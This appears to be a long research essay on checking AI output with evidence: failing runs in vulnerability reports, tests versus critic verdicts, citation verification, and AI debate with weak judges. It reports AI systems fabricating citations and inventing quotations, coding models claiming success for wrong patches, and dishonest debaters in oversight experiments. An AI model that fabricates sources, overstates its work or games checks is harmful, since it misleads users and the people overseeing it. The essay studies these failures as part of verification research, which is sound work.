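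In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks free software for security flaws, sent the project 45 reports of vulnerabilities, together with reproducers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about

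The maintainers agreed that the problem was real in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but agreed with the label "vulnerability" in only 5 (11%). They had recently raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so they might have accepted the label more often a year earlier. Even so, the reproducible part of each report was far more reliable than the scanner's judgment of what it meant.

Earlier in 2026, a little under 60% of curl's vulnerability reports described a real problem. The rise to 91% doesn't isolate the effect of reproducers, because many of the earlier reports had them too, the project had stopped paying for reports, and models had improved.

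Stenberg advises reporters to include a self-contained reproducer. The team needs one to see the problem and test the fix, so a report without one leaves that work to the maintainers. Writing a reproducer used to be a hard part of reporting a bug, but he says it now takes a prompt or two. In September, OSS-Scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years and included a complete environment for reproducing it, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

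Reproducers haven't reduced the total workload, because so many reports are now real. The maintainers took a break from vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so others can help assess them.

### Firefox and the Python extensions

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities by reading code. The models produced too many false positives to do this at scale.

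In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for new bugs. After twenty minutes, the model reported a memory error. Anthropic says one researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, and two colleagues then confirmed it. By the time they filed the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* explains that the reports included minimal test cases, which let its security team verify each issue quickly. Mozilla no longer had to rely on Anthropic's judgment of which crashes mattered.

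Anthropic sent 112 reports. Mozilla identified 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes those 90 as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors. The table compares these reports with the two batches from curl.

| Batch | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Other bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
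| curl, Mythos scan | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| curl, OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |
| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 | 112 | 22 | 90 | 0 |

The zero for Firefox comes from subtraction, because neither company published a count of rejected reports. Also, many of the Firefox reports described crashes, which are easy to recognise as faults.

Mozilla has since built its own system, in which a model must write and run a test case for each suspected bug. The system discards any it can't reproduce. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that this system found using Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits better models as well as better methods. It doesn't say how many suspected bugs the system discarded, so we can't calculate an accuracy rate from the 271.

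Requiring a failing run would also exclude some real bugs. *Using LLMs to find Python C-extension bugs* (Edge, 2026) describes how hobbyist Daniel Diniz used Claude Code to search 44 Python extensions written in C. Thirteen agents each looked for a different kind of bug. Diniz then reviewed the findings, wrote reproducers where he could, and sent the results privately to the maintainers.

He counted more than 575 confirmed bugs, with an estimated 10–15% false positives after review, but had reproduced only about 140 of them. If 15% of the 575 were false, about 489 were real, and around 350 of those had no reproducer. A strict rule would have excluded them. Some of the bugs appear only when a memory allocation fails at a particular moment, which is hard to arrange in a test.

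For Diniz, "confirmed" often meant only that the bug had passed review. A maintainer who wanted more certainty could start with the 140 and leave the others until later.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and fix vulnerabilities in free software without human help. Seven teams reached the final, which lasted about 143 hours and used software with 63 known vulnerabilities, most planted by the organisers.

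A system scored for finding a vulnerability only if it submitted a "proof of vulnerability". *PatchIsland* (2026) defines this as an input that triggers the vulnerability when run through a test program the organisers supplied.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists each team's submissions, excluding duplicates. Together, the teams submitted 241 proofs of vulnerability, of which 203 (84%) were correct, and 202 patches (changes meant to fix a vulnerability), of which 99 (49%) were correct. Two teams sent bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks, and without them the rates were 93% for proofs and 82% for patches.

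Teams lost points for wrong submissions. A system that was right half the time on a task lost 6% of its points for that task, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These penalties moved the team Theori from second place to third.

A single run can miss a real bug. One of the planted flaws caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran an input only once discarded valid proofs.

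The final also included a small comparison of evidence with verdicts. The organisers sent the systems 13 warnings like those from tools that scan code without running it, eight of them real and five false. The systems had to classify each warning as real or false.

The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on a model's judgment and got 10 of the 13 warnings right. Shellphish, which also used a model as judge, got 9 right. A team that called every warning real would have gotten 8 right. Team Atlanta accepted a warning only when it matched one of the team's own crashes. It accepted 8 warnings, and 6 of them were real.

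In the other two cases, Team Atlanta had matched a crash to a false warning. An input can crash a program without confirming the claim it is meant to support, so the judge has to check that the crash and the claim involve the same fault. Team Atlanta's method also couldn't reject a false warning and could only leave it unanswered. Thirteen warnings are too few to say which method was better.

### Choosing between patches

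Developers often have a model write several patches for the same problem and then need to pick one. They can run tests on the patches, or ask a critic which looks right. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects.

The coding model wrote 26 patches for each problem. It solved 34.4% of the problems with a single attempt. At least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of the problems, which is the score a perfect method of choosing among them would have reached.

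For the test-based method, the researchers trained a second model to write tests for each problem. They first removed patches that did worse on the project's existing tests, then chose the patch that passed the most new tests. For the verdict-based method, they trained a critic to say yes or no when asked if a patch was correct, and scored each patch by the probability the critic gave to "yes". The critic saw the patch and a record of the coding model's work, including its comments.

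| Method | Problems for which it chose a correct patch |
|---|---|
| Critic's verdict | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Both together | 51.0% |

The combined method first keeps only the patches with the highest verdict scores. It then ranks those patches by the number of tests each one passed plus its verdict score, which is between 0 and 1 and so only breaks ties. Suppose the critic gives patches A, B and C verdict scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and they pass 7, 7 and 8 tests. If the method keeps the top two, it drops C even though C passed the most tests, and A beats B by 7.9 to 7.6.

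Using tests and verdicts together closed about 55% of the gap between making a single attempt and always choosing the best of several, compared with about 30% for either alone. Combining them helped this much because they tend to fail on different problems.

On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. Many tests passed even on the original faulty code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Others failed even on the correct solution, mostly because the tests themselves contained bugs.

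Some tests were "toxic", meaning that they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. For the second-largest-value function, a test that expects 3 for `[3, 3, 1]` would be toxic, because it passes the original code and fails the correct version. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up to 10% of the tests on some problems. Keeping only the patches with the best verdict scores probably reduced their effect, since the combined method scored 49.8% without that step.

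These tests are unchecked witnesses, since nobody confirmed the results they expected. The Firefox crashes, which needed no expected result, were much stronger evidence.

A coding model's confident claims also seem able to mislead this kind of critic. When Jain and colleagues trained the critic on the patches alone, without the record of the coding model's work, its score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. That record may include useful evidence, such as the output of a test the coding model had run. But in one case where the critic accepted a wrong patch, its attention scores were highest on the coding model's claims of success, including "Great! The fix works." Attention scores are only a rough guide to why a model gave an answer.

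Newer work describes a similar trade-off. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that tests may need a separate working environment for each problem, while verdicts need fewer resources but are sometimes influenced by style. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that verdict scores can give more detailed feedback than tests when training coding models, but that a critic shouldn't be judged only on how well it picks the best patch from a set. Its scores should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the patches scoring 0.8 are correct. A critic can rank 26 patches well and still score all of them far too high, which would mislead a judge with only one patch to consider.

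Many bad patches pass even good tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents inputs that triggered the vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. Experts then reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the failure and passed the project's tests. They rejected 26 of 57 patches (46%) from one agent and 20 of 53 (38%) from the other. Some patches for infinite loops only capped the number of iterations. Another stopped image-processing software from crashing but made the colours at the edges wrong.

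### What a failing run leaves open

A failing run shows what a program did, but the judge still has to decide whether the program should have done it. The three false positives from the Mythos scan of curl described real behaviour that the documentation already mentioned. Checking a reproducer against the documentation is usually quick.

The failure may also depend on conditions that never occur in practice. Stenberg complains that models now combine curl's many options in "crazy" ways that no real application is likely to use. Other reports describe misbehaviour that happens every time, so a developer would notice it immediately.

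People can accept the same failing run and still disagree about whether to fix the bug, because they disagree about which conditions are realistic. In the discussion below Edge's article, one reader argued that a program that has run out of memory should stop, so bugs in how it handles the shortage hardly matter. Diniz replied that a Python program can often recover, for instance when a single request is for far too much memory.

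Firefox has several layers of protection, and some of Mozilla's test cases assume that an attacker has already broken through the first. For these tests, the model may change the part of Firefox's code that the attacker would control. Such a test can reveal a real weakness in the second layer, but it doesn't show that a malicious website could reach that weakness.

Deciding how serious a bug is takes further judgment. Mozilla rates many memory errors as high-severity from the type of crash alone, without testing whether an attacker could use them. Anthropic tested this for the bugs it had found in Firefox. In several hundred attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack in two cases, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. A stronger model might have produced more working attacks.

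Mozilla rates bugs cautiously on purpose. It assumes that any of these errors could be exploited with enough effort, so it is less likely to dismiss a dangerous one and has more time to find and fix bugs. Smaller projects may not be able to do this. Maurycy Pawłowski-Wieroński, who tried Diniz's tool on Python itself, told him that unless a bug is critical, fixing it is often just a distraction, even if it is reproducible every time. Diniz agreed that not every finding is worth fixing and said he would let the maintainers decide.

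## Is a cited source as good as a counterexample?

A critic of a news summary or a legal brief has no program to run. Its evidence is usually a source that contradicts the answer, often with a quotation. Readers tend to find this persuasive. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which showing sources beside an AI model's answer seemed to make the answer more credible. Whether a source deserves that trust depends on four questions:

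1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words?
3. Does the passage, read in context, support the critic's claim?
4. Is the source itself right?

Suppose a model writes that a town's library opened in 1932. A critic objects that it opened in 1931, and quotes the local newspaper as saying that the library "will open its doors in the spring of 1931". A text search of the newspaper's archive finds the sentence. But the article dates from 1929, when the council had just approved the plans. The sentence is a forecast, and the library could easily have opened a year late. The quotation is real, but it doesn't support the criticism.

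Suppose the critic finds a 1950s guidebook that gives 1931 as the year the library opened. This passage supports the criticism, but the guidebook's author may have copied the planned date. To settle the matter, someone would have to look for a report of the opening or the council's records.

A computer can find the source and match the words with almost no help. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes judgment, and deciding whether the source is right may take research. Checking the counterexample `[3, 3, 1]` required only running the program and reading the request.

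### Finding the source

It is easier to confirm that a critic's own source is real than to confirm a critic's claim that someone else made a source up. A matching record in a good index shows that the source exists, but a failed lookup shows only that the index doesn't have it.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how models handle failed lookups of citations in legal briefs. The test included 132 correct citations that returned nothing from CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of these as fabricated or wrong. GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere, reported 25.0%.

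Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took more care over the same problem when they checked 111 million references in scientific papers. They matched 95.1% by searching two large indexes by title. They then cut the unmatched share to 1.54% by dropping entries that weren't academic references and correcting badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. They compared the remaining unmatched rate with the rate before language models came into wide use, and attributed only the excess to AI. For 2025, they estimated 146,932 non-existent references in four collections of papers.

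Invented references are hard to spot by eye. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists that combine real surnames from the field, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. A lookup that requires an exact title will miss real papers whose titles were mistyped, while a looser one may accept these near-copies.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gives an early count of fabricated references by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch counted a web address as fabricated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy.

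| What the researchers checked | Share apparently fabricated |
|---|---|
| References in literature reviews by GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| References in literature reviews by GPT-4 | 18% |
| Case citations in legal documents by GPT-4o (mid-2024) | 1.2% |
| Case citations in legal documents by GPT-5.1 | 6.6% |
| Web addresses cited by ten models and research agents | 3–13% |
| References in arXiv preprints, August 2025 | 0.4% |

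Most of these rates aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and researchers choose which references to keep in their preprints. But the two legal rows use the same 92 prompts, and the newer model did worse.

Checking also leaves many citations unresolved. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a check of 40,840 model-written citations that found 21.7% real and 42.9% fabricated. The other 35.4% could not be classified. One index was partly unavailable, which would have made some real citations look fabricated.

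An easy check helps only if someone runs it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators. When they traced preprints from bioRxiv, a biology server, to their published versions, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026.

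### Matching the words

Once a program has the text of a source, it can search for a quotation. The main difficulty is that people legitimately shorten quotations. If a lease reads "No tenant may keep (a) a dog; or (b) a horse", a lawyer may fairly quote it as "No tenant may keep … a horse", but a simple search for that exact string would fail.

*GRACE* (2026), which describes a set of questions about Canadian law, deals with this by grading how closely each quotation matches the law. Exact copies get the best grade, followed by copies that differ only in spacing or formatting, and then by quotations assembled from separate fragments that each appear word for word in the law. The researchers discarded questions with quotations that met none of these standards. But a rule that accepts fragments would also accept "tenant may keep … a horse", which reverses the meaning.

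Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*. They had a model, Grok 4.5, check human reviewers' criticisms of 101 machine-learning papers. The model could call a criticism refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence. A program then searched the paper for the quotation and downgraded the verdict if the words weren't there.

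Eight consecutive words are enough to identify a particular passage, and requiring them rules out evidence stitched together from short fragments. The model still has to judge whether the passage answers the criticism. Of 5,527 concrete criticisms, meaning those that the paper itself could settle, the model judged 18.2% to be refuted.

One reviewer was surprised to see no mention of a paper by de Haan and colleagues on imitation learning. The checker found a sentence discussing that paper, so it marked the criticism as refuted. But the reviewer had read the submitted version, and the checker read the final one. The authors may have added the sentence in response to the review, and Liu, Guo and colleagues couldn't check because they didn't have the submitted versions. Many of the other refutations are uncertain for the same reason, because 89.1% of all the refuted claims alleged that something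 was missing.

AI oversight researchers have also used automatic checks of quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read. Whenever a debater quoted the story, a program checked the quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

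With a GPT-4-Turbo judge, accuracy was lowest when the judge saw arguments without quotations and highest when it saw only quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, so the debaters' own words made it easier to defend a wrong answer. Model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Removing a quotation that fails verification would be safer than labeling it.

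Verified quotations could still mislead. In another version of the experiment, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Human judges were then right 78% of the time, compared with 88% after a debate, although the program checked quotations in both versions. When the single model misled a judge, the most common reason was that the judge had failed to draw out the key quotations, which an opposing debater would have a reason to supply.

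### Showing that something is missing

One passage that mentions de Haan is enough to refute the criticism "this paper never mentions de Haan". To confirm the criticism, someone has to check the whole paper, just as proving a program correct means showing that no input makes it fail.

Searching for one phrase isn't enough, because authors use different names for the same thing. A paper that never uses the phrase "weight decay" may call it "L2 regularisation", or mention it only in a figure that a text search can't read. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore required their checker to search for at least three terms, such as synonyms and abbreviations, before upholding a claim of absence. Three failed searches are reasonable evidence, but a fourth term could still find the passage, perhaps in an appendix, as in the HalluPeer example.

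The checker upheld 34.1% of the concrete criticisms, which understates how many were right. A search can support a claim that something is absent, but it can't show that a number in a table is wrong or that a step in a proof doesn't follow, so correct criticisms of those kinds had to go into the undecided categories.

To test the checker, the team took 25 sentences from one paper and turned each into a complaint that the paper had left out that point. The checker should refute each complaint when it reads that paper and uphold it when it reads an unrelated one. It gave the right verdict in 48 of 50 cases. The test was fairly easy, since the complaints used the first paper's wording and the second paper was on a different topic.

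### Judging whether the passage supports the claim

AI research reports show how much harder this is than finding the source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, collected reports from 14 models. They tested whether each link worked, then had a model judge whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
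|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may be too harsh. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every preceding sentence without its own link, including some the page may not have been meant to support. The judging model also had to fail any claim it was unsure about. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the sentence beside it.

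More searching made the citations less reliable. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that their cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

Lawyers often cite an exact page, so their citations are a good test of whether a checker reads the passage or just recognises the subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. Verma then gave models the claim and the text at the new location. A second figure in the table shows the result when the prompt told the model to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just for being on topic.

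| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |

With the stricter prompt, every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more correct citations. Some of the altered pages may have supported the claim by chance, so the models may have done slightly better than the table shows. Stronger models have come out since.

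Hobbs and Hinson report results on a broader test of 29,320 claims, each paired with a text that may or may not support it. The best systems score about 79.5 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Two of the models they tested accepted about 89% of supported claims and about a third of unsupported ones.

That error rate would remove much of the benefit of checking. In the earlier worked example, an upheld witness raised the chance of a flaw from 63% to 99%. Suppose the witnesses were citations, every source was right, and the checker made mistakes at these rates. Of the 240 witnesses against flawed answers, 120 were valid and 120 were not. The checker would uphold 89% of the valid ones and a third of the invalid ones, or about 147 in all. It would also uphold a third of the 140 witnesses against correct answers, or about 47. The answer would then be flawed in 147 of the 194 cases with an upheld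 citation, or about 76%.

### Judging whether the source is right

When the dispute is about what a source says, a short quotation with a plain meaning is almost as good as a failing run. A critic who objects that a summary misstates a contract needs only the contract as evidence. Khan and colleagues' quotations were unusually strong evidence because a story's text determines its plot.

A claim about the outside world is different, because a source can be mistaken. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates 3,996 sources cited by AI systems on eight measures, including accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority. Such ratings help a judge decide which sources to doubt first, but they can't settle a particular fact, because a respected newspaper can print a wrong date that an amateur's website gets right.

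A source can also suit one question but not another, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points out that checks of support usually ignore this. A manufacturer's website is a good source for a battery's advertised capacity, but a poor one for whether the battery outlasts its rivals. If a critic quotes the website accurately on the second point, the quotation still passes every check of wording and support.

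### Whether a second model repeats the first one's errors

If one model writes a citation and another checks it, both may make the same mistake, because they may have learned from similar text and may both treat a familiar subject as proof. The judge would then see the two models agree and trust the citation too much.

Good evidence supports this worry. In one of Verma's examples, a claim quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, invented a sentence and attributed it to the page. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, its explanation included an explicit statement that it wrongly attributed to the page.

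Adding more models doesn't reliably help. Hobbs and Hinson's system combines three models from different companies and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0, while the strictest of the three scored 79.6 alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, when the other two models both confidently found a claim supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, though they did so for only a fifth of the claims. The 98.7% also depends on how many of the claims were supported to begin with.

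Lookups and text searches avoid the problem because their results don't depend on a model's opinion. When GPT-5 failed to notice that a citation with a verbatim quotation pointed to the wrong page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. A text search would have flagged all of those citations, however convincing GPT-5's explanation was.

This independence has limits. A source can't be searched without its text, and about a fifth of the court opinions that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. An index can also come to contain the errors it is used to detect. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented title could pass once enough authors had copied it.

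A model can also run a check and not use the result. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests web addresses, and three of the models cut their broken links to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were broken. Liu, Guo and colleagues' eight-word rule avoids this problem because a program applies the downgrade and the model can't reverse it.

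## Can a weaker judge check what a stronger critic shows?

A program can run a failing input or search for a quotation even if the judge knows very little. But many of a critic's claims are about a step in an argument, and someone has to follow the argument to check them. As AI systems improve, the judge will often be weaker than both the critic and the system that wrote the answer. The critic would be little help if the judge had to understand the whole answer. Researchers working on AI debate study how much a judge can settle by checking one small point.

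### Narrowing a dispute to one point

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI models to argue in front of a human judge. Each model answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Because one model wins only if the other loses, training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

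The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a model called Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Her opponent, Bob, can make her break the claim down:

1. Alice says that four of the seven are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. Bob disputes the three.
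2. Alice says that one of those is between 8 and 11 and two are between 12 and 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice says that one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for primality. Alice couldn't hide a wrong total, because her count for at least one half of the range would have to be wrong too. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 100 rounds, even though nobody could test all those numbers individually.

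In complexity theory, a judge who can check a single certificate can settle problems in NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to debate perfectly.

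They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That comparison overstates debate's advantage, because the liar had to name a false digit in advance and the judge then chose between only two digits. When the judge could choose any digit and every wrong one counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

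The players could choose pixels but couldn't change them, much as a debater can choose which verified quotations to show. The liar did best when claiming that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because players could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had a line.

When the judge is human, a debate has to end in a step that a person can check. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow it to a single inference, whose logic the judge could check without understanding all the terms. But people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind.

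### Checking one step of a long computation

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Working that out could take an enormous computation, and the original theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for answers that a model can write out step by step.

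Suppose model A adds up a thousand numbers and writes down the running total after each one. If the final total is wrong, at least one running total doesn't equal the previous one plus the next number. Model B identifies that step, and the judge checks it with one addition.

The same idea works when some steps call for human judgment, such as whether a passage in a contract means what the client wanted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if those judgments are consistent, the judge needs only a fixed number of them, however long the computation is. The judge's other work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps require only about one and a half times as much of that work as a million. An honest debater needs little more computation than the task requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

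People often disagree, so in another version of the protocol, A predicts how they will answer. In one example, A reviews research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study as clearly flawed, and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

This version can require the judge to ask a very large number of people. That number grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in people's judgments can affect the final result. Even when K is 1, the published protocol asks for about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, which is too many to be practical. The theorem concerns how the judge's work grows with the length of the computation, and once K reaches roughly the square root of the number of steps, the protocol no longer saves any work.

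The theorems also assume that a patient person could have checked the whole written-out answer, that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and that those judgments are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions, or when a dishonest model can write an argument whose flaw is too hard for an honest one to find. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similarly efficient checks that need only one model and no opponent.)

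People take part only during training. Once the system is in use, everyone trusts A's output unless B objects. When B doesn't object, that amounts to a verdict of "correct" with nothing for anyone to check.

### Five critics with weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether real models can do the judge's job. A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem. A copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the answer is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer. For comparison, the paper also tests "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic.

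The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for a new grid that follows the same rule. To mark the judges, the researchers checked whether each answer was right using hidden tests or, for the puzzles, an exact target grid.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which takes both kinds of verdict into account. For "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 score combines them:

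F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for "correct" and the F1 score for "incorrect". If 700 of 1,000 answers are right and a judge accepts all 1,000, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The table shows how much macro-F1 rose when debate replaced consultancy, and how often judges did their own checking, such as tracing the code or working out the puzzle's rule. Each range covers two formats, one with the later speeches and one without.

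| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
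| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The critic clearly helped three of the five judges. The changes for the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. Those two also checked much less for themselves after a critic responded, and mostly repeated what the debaters said.

The checking rates are rough. They cover only verdicts that turned out to be right, and each figure for the code pairs is based on 51 to 89 reviewed cases. Claude Opus labelled the cases, and no person checked a sample of the labels. Still, a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be just noise.

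Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 60% of the wrong programs when it had only the proposer's defence, and about a third when it also had a critic. With a critic, Opus 4.5 went from accepting about 70% of the wrong grids to just under half, which is a large improvement but still makes it a poor safeguard.

### Did the judges check the evidence or copy the verdict?

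The next table gives error rates from the same experiment, which help distinguish between these explanations. Each rate is the share of all answers that the judge, or the critic alone, classified wrongly.

| Judge | Answer only | With proposer's defence | With critic's opening | Full debate | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 19% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
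| Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 18% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 23% | 22% | 24% |

The three judges that improved were almost exactly as accurate as their critics, so they would have done about as well by copying the critic's verdict and ignoring its reasons. The experiment had no condition in which the judge saw only the verdict, so we can't tell how much the evidence added. The high checking rates suggest that these judges did look at the evidence, but doing so may not have changed many decisions.

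Rebuttals made almost no difference either. For the same three judges, the verdict after the critic's opening matched the verdict after the full debate on 94–99% of problems. In the theory, rebuttals narrow a large dispute to a small one, but these answers were short enough for the critic to name a specific error straight away. The result may not hold for a thousand-page proof.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when its verdicts are better than the judge's own and the judge treats the critic's claims as something to check. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two, so we can't tell from these five pairs which matters more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their shorter account of the work, they recommend testing for both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate.

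A critic probably needs to give better verdicts than its judge only when the judge can't check reliably. The gpt-oss critic was wrong 20% of the time and its judge only 17%, so copying the critic would have made that judge worse. But if the judge could have run every failing input the critic proposed, it could have used the valid ones and ignored the rest. A good checker could do the same with the model that called every true theorem false.

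A better judge also benefits less from a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score after a debate hardly changed, but the larger judge did much better without a critic.

### How judges mishandle good and bad evidence

One contest task asked for a tree, a branching network, with n points. A point's subtree is the point and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected requests only when s was less than n or above the maximum, but the true minimum is 2n − 1, which comes from joining every other point directly to the top one.

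Without a critic, the judge checked the sample cases and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program. It only had to confirm one bound and try one small case, without solving the problem itself.

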